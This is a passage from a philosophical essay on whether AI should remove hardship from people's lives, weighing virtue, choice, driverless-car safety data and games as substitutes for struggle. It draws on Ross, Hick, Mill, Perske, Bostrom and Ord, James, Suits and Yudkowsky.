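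The trouble probably lies in adding up small goods across a crowd and weighing the total against one person's large evil. The man under the crane suffers all the harm while the viewers get the benefit, and they wouldn't want it on those terms. Vinding's *A convergence of moral motivations* uses a definition of compassion that includes the desire to relieve the other person's distress, so leaving the man there for the good of the viewers' characters would go against what every compassionate viewer wanted. The comparative principle is convincing for one pain and one response, but it needs some limit on adding when it is applied to a crowd.

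### Ross and the rank of virtue

W. D. Ross, a contemporary of Moore, would have rejected the table for a different reason. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argues that virtue belongs to a higher order of value than pleasure, so no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Skelton (2024), in *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, reads him as ranking virtue above the avoidance of pain in the same way. If so, even the slightest compassion would outweigh the worst agony.

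The first of Ross's two arguments is that people often feel a duty to become morally better but hardly ever feel a duty to get pleasure for themselves, which he takes as a sign that virtue is infinitely superior to pleasure. Skelton finds it strange for Ross to argue this, because Ross had already said that if a person's own pleasure is good, getting it can be a duty. Even if there were no such duty, it wouldn't follow that virtue is infinitely superior. The argument is also weak when applied to pain, because people who could easily prevent their own serious suffering and don't bother seem to be doing something wrong.

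Ross's other argument is that if pleasure and virtue could be measured on one scale, a torturer's pleasure could be intense enough to make the torture good on the whole, which Ross thinks is impossible. Skelton answers with a suggestion from Hurka that each extra unit of pleasure might add less value than the one before, with the total value levelling off below what it would take to outweigh the victim's pain and the torturer's vice. Skelton also doubts that every malicious pleasure is bad on the whole, since laughing at a rival's minor embarrassment may be a little naughty but still fine.

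Ross's ranking has consequences that are very hard to believe. Hurka notes that, on this ranking, a virtuous person in constant agony would have an overwhelmingly good life, and making them slightly less virtuous but ecstatically happy would make that life worse. Skelton describes someone who could prevent a serious illness by lying to persuade another person to hand over surplus medicine, though the lie would very slightly worsen the liar's character. Ross would have to say that the illness is a better outcome than the slight decline in character.

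Ross worried that his ideal life would look ascetic. He answered that virtue and knowledge are among the surest sources of happiness, and that people pursue them more effectively if they take time off to enjoy themselves. Skelton replies that pleasure doesn't need this justification, particularly for children, whose play is good whether or not it helps them acquire virtue later. Ross was more flexible about duties. He is best known for holding that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and that any of them can give way to another when enough is at stake. Skelton thinks he should have treated goods the same way, and that seems right.

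Ross's views give little support to keeping a harm, though. He thought it vicious to want someone else to suffer, and anyone who prolonged a person's pain to produce virtue would want that person to suffer. Virtue can also be a reason to remove harms. Vinding, in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, suggests that people may want to live in a society whose members are compassionate and effective at reducing suffering.

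### Where the principle stops

The comparative principle covers attitudes to evils, so it doesn't apply to achievements, which are directed at goals such as proving a theorem or reaching the top of a mountain. A climber isn't responding to the badness of the mountain, and the effort of climbing isn't in itself an evil. So there is no evil whose badness must exceed the achievement's value, and the principle gives no reason to think that a world with neither difficulty nor achievement would be better than a world with both.

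According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore saw no intrinsic value in achievement or in actively changing the world, and his chief goods were admiring beauty and loving other people. He therefore never had to weigh the loss of achievement against the removal of a harm. Anyone who accepts Bradford's theory can agree with everything Moore says about compassion and still object to an assistant that does the student's homework.

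The principle does apply to the student's frustration. If the student gets frustrated and keeps going, the perseverance is good, but it doesn't outweigh the frustration, so nobody should make the assignment more frustrating to give students something to endure. An assistant that reworded a confusing question would remove a little perseverance along with the frustration, but the student would still do the same mathematics.

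For the lonely person, the principle covers the kindness of people who feel sorry for them, and perhaps their own fortitude, but not friendship. Hurka analyses a loving relationship as a combination of enjoyment, knowledge of another person, shared goals and virtue, and most of that isn't a response to anything bad. If a chatbot eased the loneliness but left the person without friends, they could therefore lose something valuable that the principle doesn't justify giving up. The principle also doesn't settle whether the driver should keep driving, because her freedom isn't an attitude to crashes.

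Medical research falls in between. A scientist who spends twenty years finding a cure for a disease has both hated an evil and achieved something difficult. The value of the hatred is always smaller than the badness of the disease. The value of the achievement isn't limited in this way, so if the disease were as mild as a cold, the achievement of finding a brilliant cure might in theory outweigh all the harm the disease caused. But this would still be a poor reason to preserve colds, because, as with Bradford's washboard, there are plenty of other difficult things to do.

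### Suffering that nothing outweighs

The arguments so far allow a great enough good to outweigh an evil. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that prioritize reducing suffering, and some of its defenders hold that no good of any kind or size can compensate for extreme suffering.

Some positions are milder than this one. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a pain is exactly as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good. Moore thought that pain is far worse than pleasure is good. Hurka describes a view that also gives extra weight to intense pain. On that view, it is more important to help one person in intense pain than two people whose pains are each just over half as intense, even though the two have slightly more pain between them. A large enough benefit could still outweigh the intense pain, but the stronger suffering-focused view doesn't allow that.

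The view is attractive because of what extreme suffering is like. *Suffering and the Primacy of Virtue* discusses William Rowe's example of a fawn left alive but horribly burned by a forest fire, and quotes Jamie Mayerfeld's remark that suffering "cries out for its own abolition". It would seem grotesque to respond to the fawn's suffering by pointing out how much other animals were enjoying themselves. The view also solves part of the problem about crowds. It implies that if the man under the crane is in agony, no number of sympathetic viewers can make the accident good, though it doesn't help with the case where he has only broken his wrist.

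The view has the same structure as Ross's, with extreme suffering in place of virtue, and is open to a similar objection. Hurka argues that claims of infinite superiority are generally dubious, because whatever makes a thing good at all seems to make it good enough to outweigh other things sometimes. A defender can answer that Ross's claim covered even the smallest amount of virtue, whereas this one covers only the worst suffering. But then suffering must become extreme at some point, and one person just past that point would take priority over a million people just short of it, even though each of them suffers nearly as much.

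Risk is an even bigger difficulty. A car crash can cause extreme suffering. If no good can compensate for that, it is hard to see how driving for pleasure, or to a wedding, could justify even a tiny chance of a crash. A defender who allows small risks is letting ordinary goods count against extreme suffering. The view is most useful as a warning about the worst cases. An AI system that met someone in agony should not weigh what the agony might do for their character, but a student's frustration with algebra is far less severe.

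### Hick's argument about character

John Hick's theodicy, *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), raises a different challenge. Hick, a philosopher of religion, argues that people start out morally immature and have to form their characters through their own choices, in a world he calls, borrowing from Keats, a vale of soul-making. He asks readers to imagine a world in which nobody could come to any harm. A murderer's bullets would melt into the air, and a robbed bank's safe would be full again. Cruelty would have no victims, generosity would have no use because nobody would need help, and there would be no danger to face bravely. Hick concludes that people in such a world would have no way of becoming good.

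This argument is stronger than saying that suffering is good because it gives people something to pity. The good here is a person's whole character, which takes years to form and isn't an attitude to any one evil, so the comparative principle doesn't clearly apply to it. Whether hardship improves people is partly an empirical question about growth after trauma, but we can suppose for now that it sometimes does.

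The usual reply is that Hick's argument would also count against medicine and rescue. If hardship exists for the good of the people who face it, a doctor who cures a child's leukaemia is interfering with that good, because the ordeal might have formed the child's character and the parents'. A lifeguard who saves a drowning swimmer is also interfering, by ending a chance for courage.

Hick answers that curing and rescuing form character. People become compassionate by fighting suffering, so the suffering has to be something they are right to fight. But this concedes most of the opponent's point, because it may explain why a world should contain problems but gives no reason to leave any particular problem unsolved. It also requires people to try sincerely to solve each problem, and a doctor can't do that while hoping to fail. When vaccination wiped out smallpox, it ended every future chance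 to nurse a smallpox patient, and nobody thinks the vaccinators should have held back for that reason.

Hick also accepted that much suffering crushes people and teaches them nothing. He appealed to mystery and to a life after death in which their growth could be completed, but a software designer can't rely on either.

His argument has more force against removing nearly all hardship at once than against treating one patient, which leaves the rest of that patient's life as difficult as before. An AI system with a billion users could change daily life for all of them, which puts it a little closer to the position of Hick's God. If it settled every quarrel and did every chore, people might have few occasions left for patience or generosity. That would be a reason to make sure people still had demanding things to do for one another, but not a reason to leave anyone ill.

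In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche accuses compassionate people of rushing to remove an individual's misfortune without knowing what it means in that person's life, where it may be healing an old wound or closing off a period of the past. *Suffering and the Primacy of Virtue* describes Christine Swanton's tentative proposal for developing this idea, in which whether suffering is bad for someone would depend on that person's character, and a strong person could make it good by handling it well.

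The paper raises some convincing doubts. Grief for a dead friend could lead to something good, but it is very hard to see how the grief could be good in itself, even for the strongest person. Some suffering would devastate anybody. Small children and animals can't handle suffering well or badly, so virtue can't redeem their suffering. Nietzsche's remaining complaint is that a helper who doesn't ask may take away something the person was using, which is a good reason to ask when the person is an adult who can answer.

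### The reversal test

People may think that life should keep its present hardships only because they are used to them. In "The Reversal Test" (*Ethics*, 2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed a way to check for this kind of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer something because it is how things already are. In one study they cite, researchers offered the same choices to two groups of electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with frequent power cuts. Most people in each group preferred roughly what they already had.

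The test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad. If they think changing it in the other direction would also be bad, they are claiming that the present amount is about the best possible, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, that is a reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord mainly had human intelligence in mind, since many people oppose raising it but hardly anyone wants to lower it.

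The same reasoning applies to hardship. If someone objects that AI would make life too easy, we can ask whether it would be good for life to get harder, with more illness, longer commutes and less reliable plumbing. Almost everyone says no. But nobody chose the present amount of hardship for its effects on character. It is what antibiotics, washing machines and other advances have not yet removed. People in 1800 had far more of it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if today's amount were the right one.

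A defense of the current level can pass the test. A teacher who chooses a problem of medium difficulty has a reason for that level, since an easier one would teach the student nothing and a harder one would be hopeless. Bostrom and Ord also accept that evolution may have set some quantities at a good level, that the transition itself can have drawbacks, and that an intervention may carry unknown risks. Someone could argue that evolution set loneliness at a good level, though Cacioppo and colleagues' doubts about chronic loneliness count against this. The argument about unknown risks is better, because nobody knows what ten years of nightly conversations with a chatbot would do to a person. That is a reason for caution about this particular remedy, whatever the right amount of loneliness is.

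Bostrom and Ord add a second version for people who suspect that change itself is the problem. Suppose that many offices close, people become lonelier, and towns start weekly dinners that bring loneliness back down to its old level. Years later the offices reopen. If the dinners continue, people will be less lonely than they ever were before. Anyone who would not cancel the dinners to restore the old level of loneliness has a strong reason to think that the dinners would have been a good idea even before the offices closed.

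The test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that less hardship is always better. It also works best when the hardship is a single quantity. A harder life could mean more illness or more difficult puzzles, and people can sensibly want less of one and more of the other. Many people seek more of the kinds of difficulty they like. They sign up for marathons, learn Ancient Greek in retirement and try harder climbing routes once they have mastered easier ones. For these people, more difficulty would sometimes be good, so they don't need to defend the present amount.

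## The case for letting the person choose

A woman who spends her retirement learning Ancient Greek may hate running, while her neighbour runs marathons and was glad to give up languages at school. Neither is making a mistake. If people differ this much over which difficulties are worthwhile, any general rule about keeping or removing difficulty will be wrong for many of them. The alternative is to let the person who bears the harm and gets the good decide whether the good is worth it.

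John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. Friends may warn her, argue with her or beg her to stop, but may not force her. Mill thought the person who has to live with the result should decide, even though people sometimes choose badly. Here the harm and the good fall on the same person, so nobody is sacrificed for anyone else, whereas the man under the crane suffered while other people got the benefit.

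### Knowing best and choosing for oneself

Mill gave two reasons for leaving the choice to the person. First, people know their own good best, because they know their feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can and care more about how things turn out. Second, choosing is good in itself. Mill thought that judgement, like a muscle, grows only with use, and that a person's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if someone else could design a better one.

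The claim that people know their own interests best can be false. The driver knows how much she loves driving, but not how likely she is to crash. The lonely person knows how the nightly conversations feel, but not how they will affect friendships over time. An AI system that had read ten years of someone's messages might predict their regrets better than they could, and then an argument based on who knows best would favour letting the system decide.

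If choosing is good in itself, that is a reason for an AI not to decide for people even when it would decide well. Someone whose assistant picked the right career, city and husband for her would have many good things but little part in shaping her own life. This matters much less for small decisions, since hardly anyone feels diminished when a machine picks the quickest route to the dentist. Even if choosing is good in itself, it may not outweigh everything else. If skipping one problem would lose a student a place on a course they badly want, the good of having made that choice is small in comparison.

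### The dignity of risk

The idea that too much safety can be an insult became influential through the care of disabled people. Robert Perske, who ran an association in Omaha for children with intellectual disabilities, toured services in Sweden and Denmark and described them in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972). The title uses the standard term of the time. Members of youth clubs in Stockholm had to find their own way to the clubroom in the city centre. After an outing to an unfamiliar district, they had to get home alone, asking strangers for directions. In a workshop in Örebro, deaf young men ran heavy lathes. Because they couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, their foreman taught them to watch for the signs.

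Perske thought that overprotection stunts people's development, hurts their sense of dignity and lowers them in the eyes of others. He tells of two teenagers in an institution, Ray and Elmer, who asked to help search for a ten-year-old lost in freezing woods. The staff member they asked had to get approval from superiors, which took some time. Ray and Elmer then found the boy, and the staff realised that 75 other teenagers could have been out looking too. Perske concludes that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

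Part of Perske's case is closer to the argument for keeping difficulty than to the argument for choice. He wanted people to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk, matched to their abilities, and in his examples the staff often did the matching. Club leaders sometimes arranged to be "called away" during an outing so that the members would have to manage alone. The members may have gained confidence, but they hadn't chosen the risk.

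His argument supports choice more directly when he compares disabled people with everyone else. Some local governments required an outside fire escape and special wiring when a few disabled people moved into a two-storey house, but not when a family of the same size did. The disabled residents were denied a decision that other people got to make. A companion app that limited its hours only for users it had classed as lonely would treat them similarly, however kind the reason. Disability services now use the idea much more as an argument for choice. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* links it to self-determination and to planning services around what each person wants.

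### The God Machine

Mill's rule lets the state stop people from harming others, but a determined person can usually still do so despite the law. In 2012, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a computer that could stop such people, the God Machine. It monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it makes them change their mind or forget the idea, and they never notice. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft because, as Persson and Savulescu explain in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), interfering with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing a greater evil can justify it.

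The bioethicist John Harris replies that being good requires the freedom to do wrong. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God describes humanity as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks someone who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, because there is "no virtue in doing what you must". He would rather improve people's behaviour by educating them, which leaves them able to do wrong but gives them reasons not to.

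Persson and Savulescu answer with a case based on one by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A woman weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. A mechanism in her brain would have stopped her from deciding otherwise, but it never had to act. She decided for the same reasons as someone without the mechanism, so she seems to deserve the same credit. They add that a man who chooses to stay in a room, not knowing the door is locked, still stays freely.

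Harris's best response is that people can lose something they never try to use. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he imagines that officials have secretly cancelled someone's passport. The owner is still proud of the passport and reassured by it, but has lost the freedom to travel, even if they never go to an airport. He also mentions seriously ill people who keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case they need it. If the God Machine replaced the painkillers with sugar pills, these people would lose control over how they die, even if they never tried to take them.

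Both sides can be right. The woman can deserve credit for her decision even though she had no alternative. Harris's examples, travelling abroad and deciding how to die, show that options mainly about one's own life can be worth having even if nobody uses them. This supports letting the driver and the lonely person choose, but it doesn't show that anyone benefits from having the option of torturing a child. Persson and Savulescu consider the value of that freedom tiny compared with the harm to the victims. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, likewise says that Harris's side still has to explain why the freedom to fall outweighs the value of people acting rightly.

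Robert Sparrow raises a stronger objection to the machine's power in *Better living through chemistry*, drawing on Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being under someone else's power. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, and people living under the God Machine are unfree even if it never alters their thoughts. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. But some acts would be permanently forbidden and others permanently allowed, and the machine would stop members from voting to change either list. So if its designers had put something on the wrong list, nobody could correct the mistake.

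The case for preventing murder is much stronger than the case for a machine that nobody can overrule. An AI assistant that refuses to help plan a poisoning needs far less power than such a machine. The user can still think what they like, complain about the refusal and campaign for different rules.

### The driver and everyone else on the road

Like someone choosing to travel abroad, the driver would be risking her own life for something she loves. But she shares the road with people who haven't agreed to the risk, and the size of the risk to them matters.

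Waymo has published an analysis of the 271.3 million miles its taxis had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The company reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian and 86% fewer that injured a cyclist.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but independent research also favours its cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's finding of 68% fewer crashes comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read reports of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

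The two analyses disagree about San Francisco. The institute found a 35% reduction there, the figure ABC7 San Francisco reported and the institute's smallest among three cities. Waymo found a 90% reduction, its largest among the same three. One reason may be that the institute counted all crashes serious enough to report, whereas Waymo's figure covers only crashes with injuries. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most and for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, its overall reduction would still be about three quarters. The comparison leaves out freeways. Also, a car the driver could buy might not be as safe as Waymo's taxis.

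Suppose she drives 10,000 miles a year on city streets for thirty years. At Waymo's crash rates for human drivers, she could expect about one crash that injures somebody. If the car did the driving and were as safe as a Waymo, her chance of being in such a crash would be about one in five. Her chance of being in a crash that injures a pedestrian would be about one in ten if she drove, and less than one in a hundred if the car did.

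Sparrow and Howard base their call to ban human driving on this kind of difference. They say that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to put others at risk without their consent. Once driverless cars are safer for others, anyone who chooses to drive adds an avoidable risk. The public already rejects this kind of risk when it supports laws against drunk driving. Sparrow and Howard conclude that a human driver would then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

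In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) also compare driving by hand to driving drunk. They argue that the usual reasons for compulsory vaccination would support compulsory driverless cars, and that a ban on making and selling new standard cars would be justified.

Some replies appeal to what drivers would lose. Jordan, in *The Moral Argument(s) against Driverless Cars*, presents the writer Matthew Crawford's argument that driving is a skill that takes judgement, not a chore like washing up, and that people who gave it up would depend even more on technology companies. This explains well why drivers would mind, but it doesn't explain why cyclists should bear the risk.

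A better reply is that people are allowed to impose some avoidable risk on others. At Waymo's rates, one mile with a human driver carries about as much risk of an injury crash as five or six miles in a driverless taxi. A twenty-mile taxi ride to look at autumn leaves is therefore riskier than driving two miles by hand, and nobody wants to ban the taxi ride. Sparrow and Howard themselves note that governments could save lives by lowering speed limits but choose not to. So driving by hand shouldn't be banned just because it adds some risk. The decision should depend on how much risk it adds and how much the driver gets out of it.

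On busy streets, her enjoyment probably doesn't justify the risk. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small share of drivers cause most fatal crashes, so a careful driver is safer than the average driver. But to match Waymo's figures, she would have to be over five times as safe as the average driver for crashes with injuries, and about twenty times as safe for the most serious ones. She may also make the road worse for others without hitting anyone. Driverless cars can coordinate more easily with one another than with human drivers, who may learn to cut in front of them because the cars always give way.

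Whether the decision should be hers alone depends on where she drives. It should be on a private track with nobody else around, where she bears nearly all the risk, but not outside a school at three in the afternoon. According to an UnHerd (2019) article on whether a libertarian defence of driving could succeed, as it has for gun ownership in America, restrictions are likely to arrive gradually and begin in places such as city centres and near schools. That would fit the moral argument well, because it would restrict driving first where other people bear most of the risk.

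### When having the option is a cost

Offering people a choice can sometimes hurt them, even when nobody else is at risk. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Harmful Options* (2008) that real people can be harmed by being offered a worse option, though an ideally rational person would just refuse it and lose nothing.

Some of Yudkowsky's evidence is shaky. He suggests that someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen may enjoy it less than someone who picks from two, because they give up thirteen others. A commenter on the post points to research that found no significant effect of this kind. He also recalls an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on mental tests afterwards, but psychologists have since had trouble replicating such effects.

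Yudkowsky's best example depends on neither finding. In an imaginary video game, a corridor always visible out of the corner of the player's eye leads past all the enemies to the goal and gives the player everything they would have earned by fighting. He thinks this would make the game less fun even for someone who never used the corridor, because they would know that every fight was unnecessary. A commenter describes something similar in *Skyrim*, which lets players lower the difficulty at any time. They were tempted to do so after every hard battle.

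An assistant open in the next window is like that corridor for the student. A student who used to keep thinking when stuck now has to decide not to ask, and decide again ten minutes later. Like von Kriegstein's Liz, who was trying not to think about her novel, the student has to resist a temptation while doing mathematics. Yudkowsky doesn't measure this burden, and it may be small for people who hardly notice the assistant.

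If full solutions were removed for everyone, an engineer who needs a quick answer would lose something useful. Students could instead choose to switch them off before starting work. They would still be tempted if they could switch them back on with one click, so it might help if that change took effect only the next morning.

### Children, distress and addiction

Mill applied his principle only to adults. Children are often not the best judges of their own good, and a nine-year-old who would rather not learn fractions has little idea how that would limit them later. Another commenter on *Harmful Options* explains why parents may overrule their children: they know far more, they usually care about the child's interests, and people have long experience with parents making these decisions. An AI company may know more mathematics than the parents do, but it also wants to keep its users, and nobody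 has much experience with letting one raise children. So the exception for children gives authority to parents and teachers, and an AI system should generally follow their settings. Children still need some choices of their own because, on Mill's account, people learn to judge by choosing.

Mill thinks a passer-by may pull back a man who is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn him. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so this doesn't really override his will. If he knows the bridge might collapse and wants to cross anyway, Mill thinks the passer-by should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think properly.

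This gives an AI system a reason to delay acting on some requests. Suppose someone whose partner has just left asks their assistant, at three in the morning, to send their boss a resignation and tell all their friends never to call again. The assistant could offer to hold the messages until after breakfast. If the person still wants to send them then, they have lost only a few hours.

Long-term loneliness is different because a person can be lonely for years and still think clearly. A company that overruled them because they were sad would inflict the kind of indignity Perske described. A lonely person may have come to want less company because they have had so little, which philosophers call an adaptive preference, but that is a reason to ask them more questions before considering whether to overrule them.

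Addiction is harder because the person wants different things at different times. Someone may decide on Sunday to stop talking to their AI companion at ten every night, and then want to keep talking at ten on Tuesday. Telling the companion to respect the person's choice doesn't settle which choice to respect. On Sunday the person can think about the whole week, but on Tuesday they know how bad the evening has been. The companion could keep to the limit and let the person change it the next day. This would be much less paternalistic than enforcing a limit set by the company, because the person asked for it.

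Yudkowsky asks whether it would be kind for an agent to offer people a choice if it understood them well enough to be sure they would choose badly. He doesn't answer, though he thinks that removing all of someone's choices would clearly not help them. The claim that people know best can't justify the offer in such a case, which leaves only the value of choosing for oneself. That may be enough when the mistake would lead to a dull evening, but it is much less convincing when the mistake would leave someone addicted and less able to choose afterwards.

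### When everyone else stops

Some activities are available only if enough other people choose them too. Suppose a choir has thirty members, and each of them would rather sing than spend the evening with an AI companion, as long as at least twenty people come. With fewer, the singing is thin and they would rather stay at home. One cold week, eleven members stay at home. The nineteen who come are discouraged and don't return, and the choir closes. All thirty have lost the full choir they preferred, although nobody forced any of them to stop singing.

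Driving could disappear in a similar way without a ban. Sparrow and Howard expect insurance to be cheaper for people who give up driving. Rental companies would prefer cars without steering wheels, which would also be cheaper to make. People would become worse drivers as they got less practice, and a court might find someone negligent for taking the wheel when the car could have driven more safely. A driver might still have the legal right to drive but be unable to afford a car she can drive herself.

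A defender of individual choice can correctly say that nobody is entitled to other people's company or to cheap cars with steering wheels. The last loyal singer in a choir can't force the neighbours to join. But people can make some choices together. The choir could agree to meet every Thursday until Easter, whatever the weather. A class could vote to leave its AI assistants off for weekly problem sets, so that students who work unaided don't have to compete with AI-generated solutions.

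Such a rule also binds the students who voted against it. Their classmates can justify it by the harm to others, because each student who uses an assistant makes it harder for the rest to do without one. They shouldn't justify it by saying that working alone will be good for those who voted against it, which would be the kind of paternalism Mill rejected.

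## The case for separating the good from the harm

A class that votes to leave its AI assistants off keeps its practice at solving problems but loses the assistants' help. If the assistants gave hints and never whole solutions, the class might get both. People who favour separation think many goods are tied to a harm in this way only until somebody finds another source for the good, so it makes sense to look for one.

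Separating the good from the harm is attractive because, when it works, nobody has to sacrifice anything they care about. Sailing is one encouraging precedent. For centuries sailors carried cargo in sailing ships, and many of them drowned. Steamships took over the cargo, and people went on sailing for pleasure, with lifejackets and weather forecasts. The skill survived, and so did the arguments about tactics. But towns no longer depend on sailing boats for food, and it is hard to say how much sailors lost when that changed.

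### A substitute for war

James (1910), in *The Moral Equivalent of War*, applied the idea to war. He thought hardly any Americans would vote to erase the Civil War from their history and replace it with a peaceful transition, because they treasured the memory of its efforts and sacrifices. But he thought hardly any would start another such war to gain more memories of the same kind.

James was a pacifist, but he thought pacifists usually argued badly. They described the expense and horror of war to people who already admitted both and believed war was worth it. He wanted to offer those people another source for what they valued. In the text reprinted in *Memories and Studies* (James, 1911), he listed the virtues of "intrepidity, contempt of softness, surrender of private interest, obedience to command". He said people first gained these virtues through war but would always need them. He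 thought they could also be produced without war, since priests and doctors learn something similar from their training.

James proposed conscripting all young people for several years into an army "enlisted against *Nature*". (He evidently had young men in mind, since he expected women to value them more highly afterwards.) They would choose among jobs such as mining coal, washing dishes, building tunnels and crewing fishing boats in December. James had missed struggle at Chautauqua, and the army would supply it without a human enemy. It would also reduce an injustice. He accepted that life was hard, but was indignant that some people had nothing but toil while others, no more deserving, had none.

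The Spectator's *The Military Spirit and Pragmatism* singled out the usefulness of James's plan. A rich young man who went abroad to suffer dirt and disease for adventure would instead have to drive a dust-cart, which the article considered hardly more disgusting and of more immediate good. Some years later, a writer in The New Republic reported that more and more Americans who wanted national service, but not military service, were following James.

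James assumes that hard labour would produce the same virtues as war, and he offers little evidence for it. Wyckoff's demolition gang worked hard but mostly longed for the signal to quit. James would answer that the gang lacked a soldier's pride in serving something larger. He expected people to learn to feel that pride about their community in peacetime. *A Call to Arms?*, a paper on the essay, points out that he leaves open what kind of unity a country could develop without the threat of invasion.

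James also assumes that the work needs doing. In 1910 it did, because there was no coal without miners. If machines dug the coal and washed the dishes, nobody would need his conscripts' work. His plan also keeps the danger. Mining and winter fishing killed many men in his day, so the conscripts would have needed real courage. James separated the martial virtues from killing, but in his plan they still depend on risk and usefulness, and AI could remove both.

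James wrote in the essay that "war must have its way" until somebody organised an equivalent discipline. This may have been a fair prediction, but it would be dangerous advice, because a general could use it to justify continuing a war until somebody found a good enough substitute. When a harm is clearly worse than the loss of the good, people should stop the harm first and look for a substitute afterwards.

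### Games

In *The Grasshopper*, Suits (1978) defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full definition has three parts, which golf illustrates. Golfers want the ball in the hole, a goal anyone can understand without knowing the game. The rules forbid the easiest way to get it there, which is to carry it. And golfers accept the rules because they want to play golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, since he would rather use the machine.

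Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, describes a utopia Suits imagined, where computers that people control by telepathy meet every need and want at once. People would have nothing they had to do, so they would play games, and Suits thought designers should start work on those games now. On Yorke's reading, he thought so because some human capacities, such as the skill of forcing a checkmate, appear only when the rules of a game require them. Yorke imagines a sport whose players control every move by flexing their back muscles. A game can therefore do more than copy work that people used to do, although Yorke admits that designers may not know enough about human capacities to bring out new ones on purpose.

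Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, give rival accounts of why games are worth playing. Hurka thinks the main reason is that good games are difficult and that difficult activities are good in themselves. Bradford measures difficulty by effort, but Hurka mostly has complexity in mind, and he illustrates it with a simple count. Each goal that a person achieves other than by luck is worth 1, plus 1 for every other goal that served as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7. Suppose instead that four of the goals are steps towards two others, two steps to each, and that those two are steps towards a seventh. The four are still worth 1 each, the middle two are worth 3 each and the last is worth 7:

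4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17

If the player fails at the last goal through bad luck, only 10 remains. The count doesn't depend on what the last goal is, so winning at chess can score as high as building a bridge. People could therefore have the value of difficulty without hunger or disease to struggle against.

Hurka adds that it is good to love a good thing for the feature that makes it good. An amateur who accepts the rules because they make the game hard gets this further benefit, but a professional who cares only about the money doesn't. Hurka is less sure about brute strength. His account explains the value of chess, but he can't say why people admire the physical side of boxing and not of a pie-eating contest.

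Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play, not achievement, and *Games and the Good Life* objects to both accounts, partly because of how they define games and play. The dispute affects how well games can substitute for work. If Hurka is right, a retired surgeon who takes up chess gets more of a good that surgery gave her. If Tasioulas is right, she gets a different good and may still miss what she had.

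### Effort without suffering

*High Challenge* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an imagined future in which machines do all the work and people pass the time with computer games. The games take effort, so programmers write software to play the hard parts. Eventually people just stare at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky would rather use technology to remove "low-quality work to make way for high-quality work". An assistant would do that if it typed up the student's equations and left the proof to the student.

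Yudkowsky thinks the effort and the victory both have to be real. In a race, it matters that the other runners exist, that you might lose, and that you run on your own legs rather than press a button. He makes an exception for goals where only the result counts. Someone who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should buy one from an alien superintelligence for thirty dollars, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the enjoyment of the search. So machines could take over the problems that hurt people and leave the others for people who want them. This is harder when the same job involves both kinds of problem, as in nursing, where a nurse may find her work absorbing but her patients need whatever treatment works best.

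People might need pain as well as effort. *Serious Stories* (Yudkowsky, 2009) considers some evidence from fiction. Stories in which everything goes right are almost unreadable, and manuals tell writers to make their characters suffer. Yudkowsky suggests that the unreadable stories may lack striving, and that with enough of it they might not need pain. Someone could perhaps test this, he says. He also warns that what makes the best story differs from what makes the best life, since few people find their lives empty because they aren't in mortal danger. Fiction is therefore weak evidence that people need to suffer, whatever such a test showed.

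A better argument for pain is that it warns people of injury. People born unable to feel it have to keep checking themselves for cuts and burns. But the link between pain and protection is causal, and Yudkowsky guesses that another signal could protect people too, such as a bearable urge to pull one's hand from a fire. Nobody yet knows how to rewire a person that way, so for now the warning comes with the pain, though that might be temporary.

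The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. Yudkowsky leans towards a more modest plan, which he calls the path of courage. It would remove the pain that grinds people down and leave the kind they can recover from, so there would still be broken legs and broken hearts but "no broken people". He admits he may prefer it only because it is a smaller change. Heartbreak is probably the hardest pain to separate from its good. Someone who could lose a lover without minding at all may not have loved them much, and if so, no change to the brain could remove the grief without weakening the love.

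### Changing the rules instead of the results

*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes two problems with help that works too well. It can be so strong that a person's choices no longer affect the outcome, or so reliable that the person stops trying, as happens to some children with enormous trust funds.

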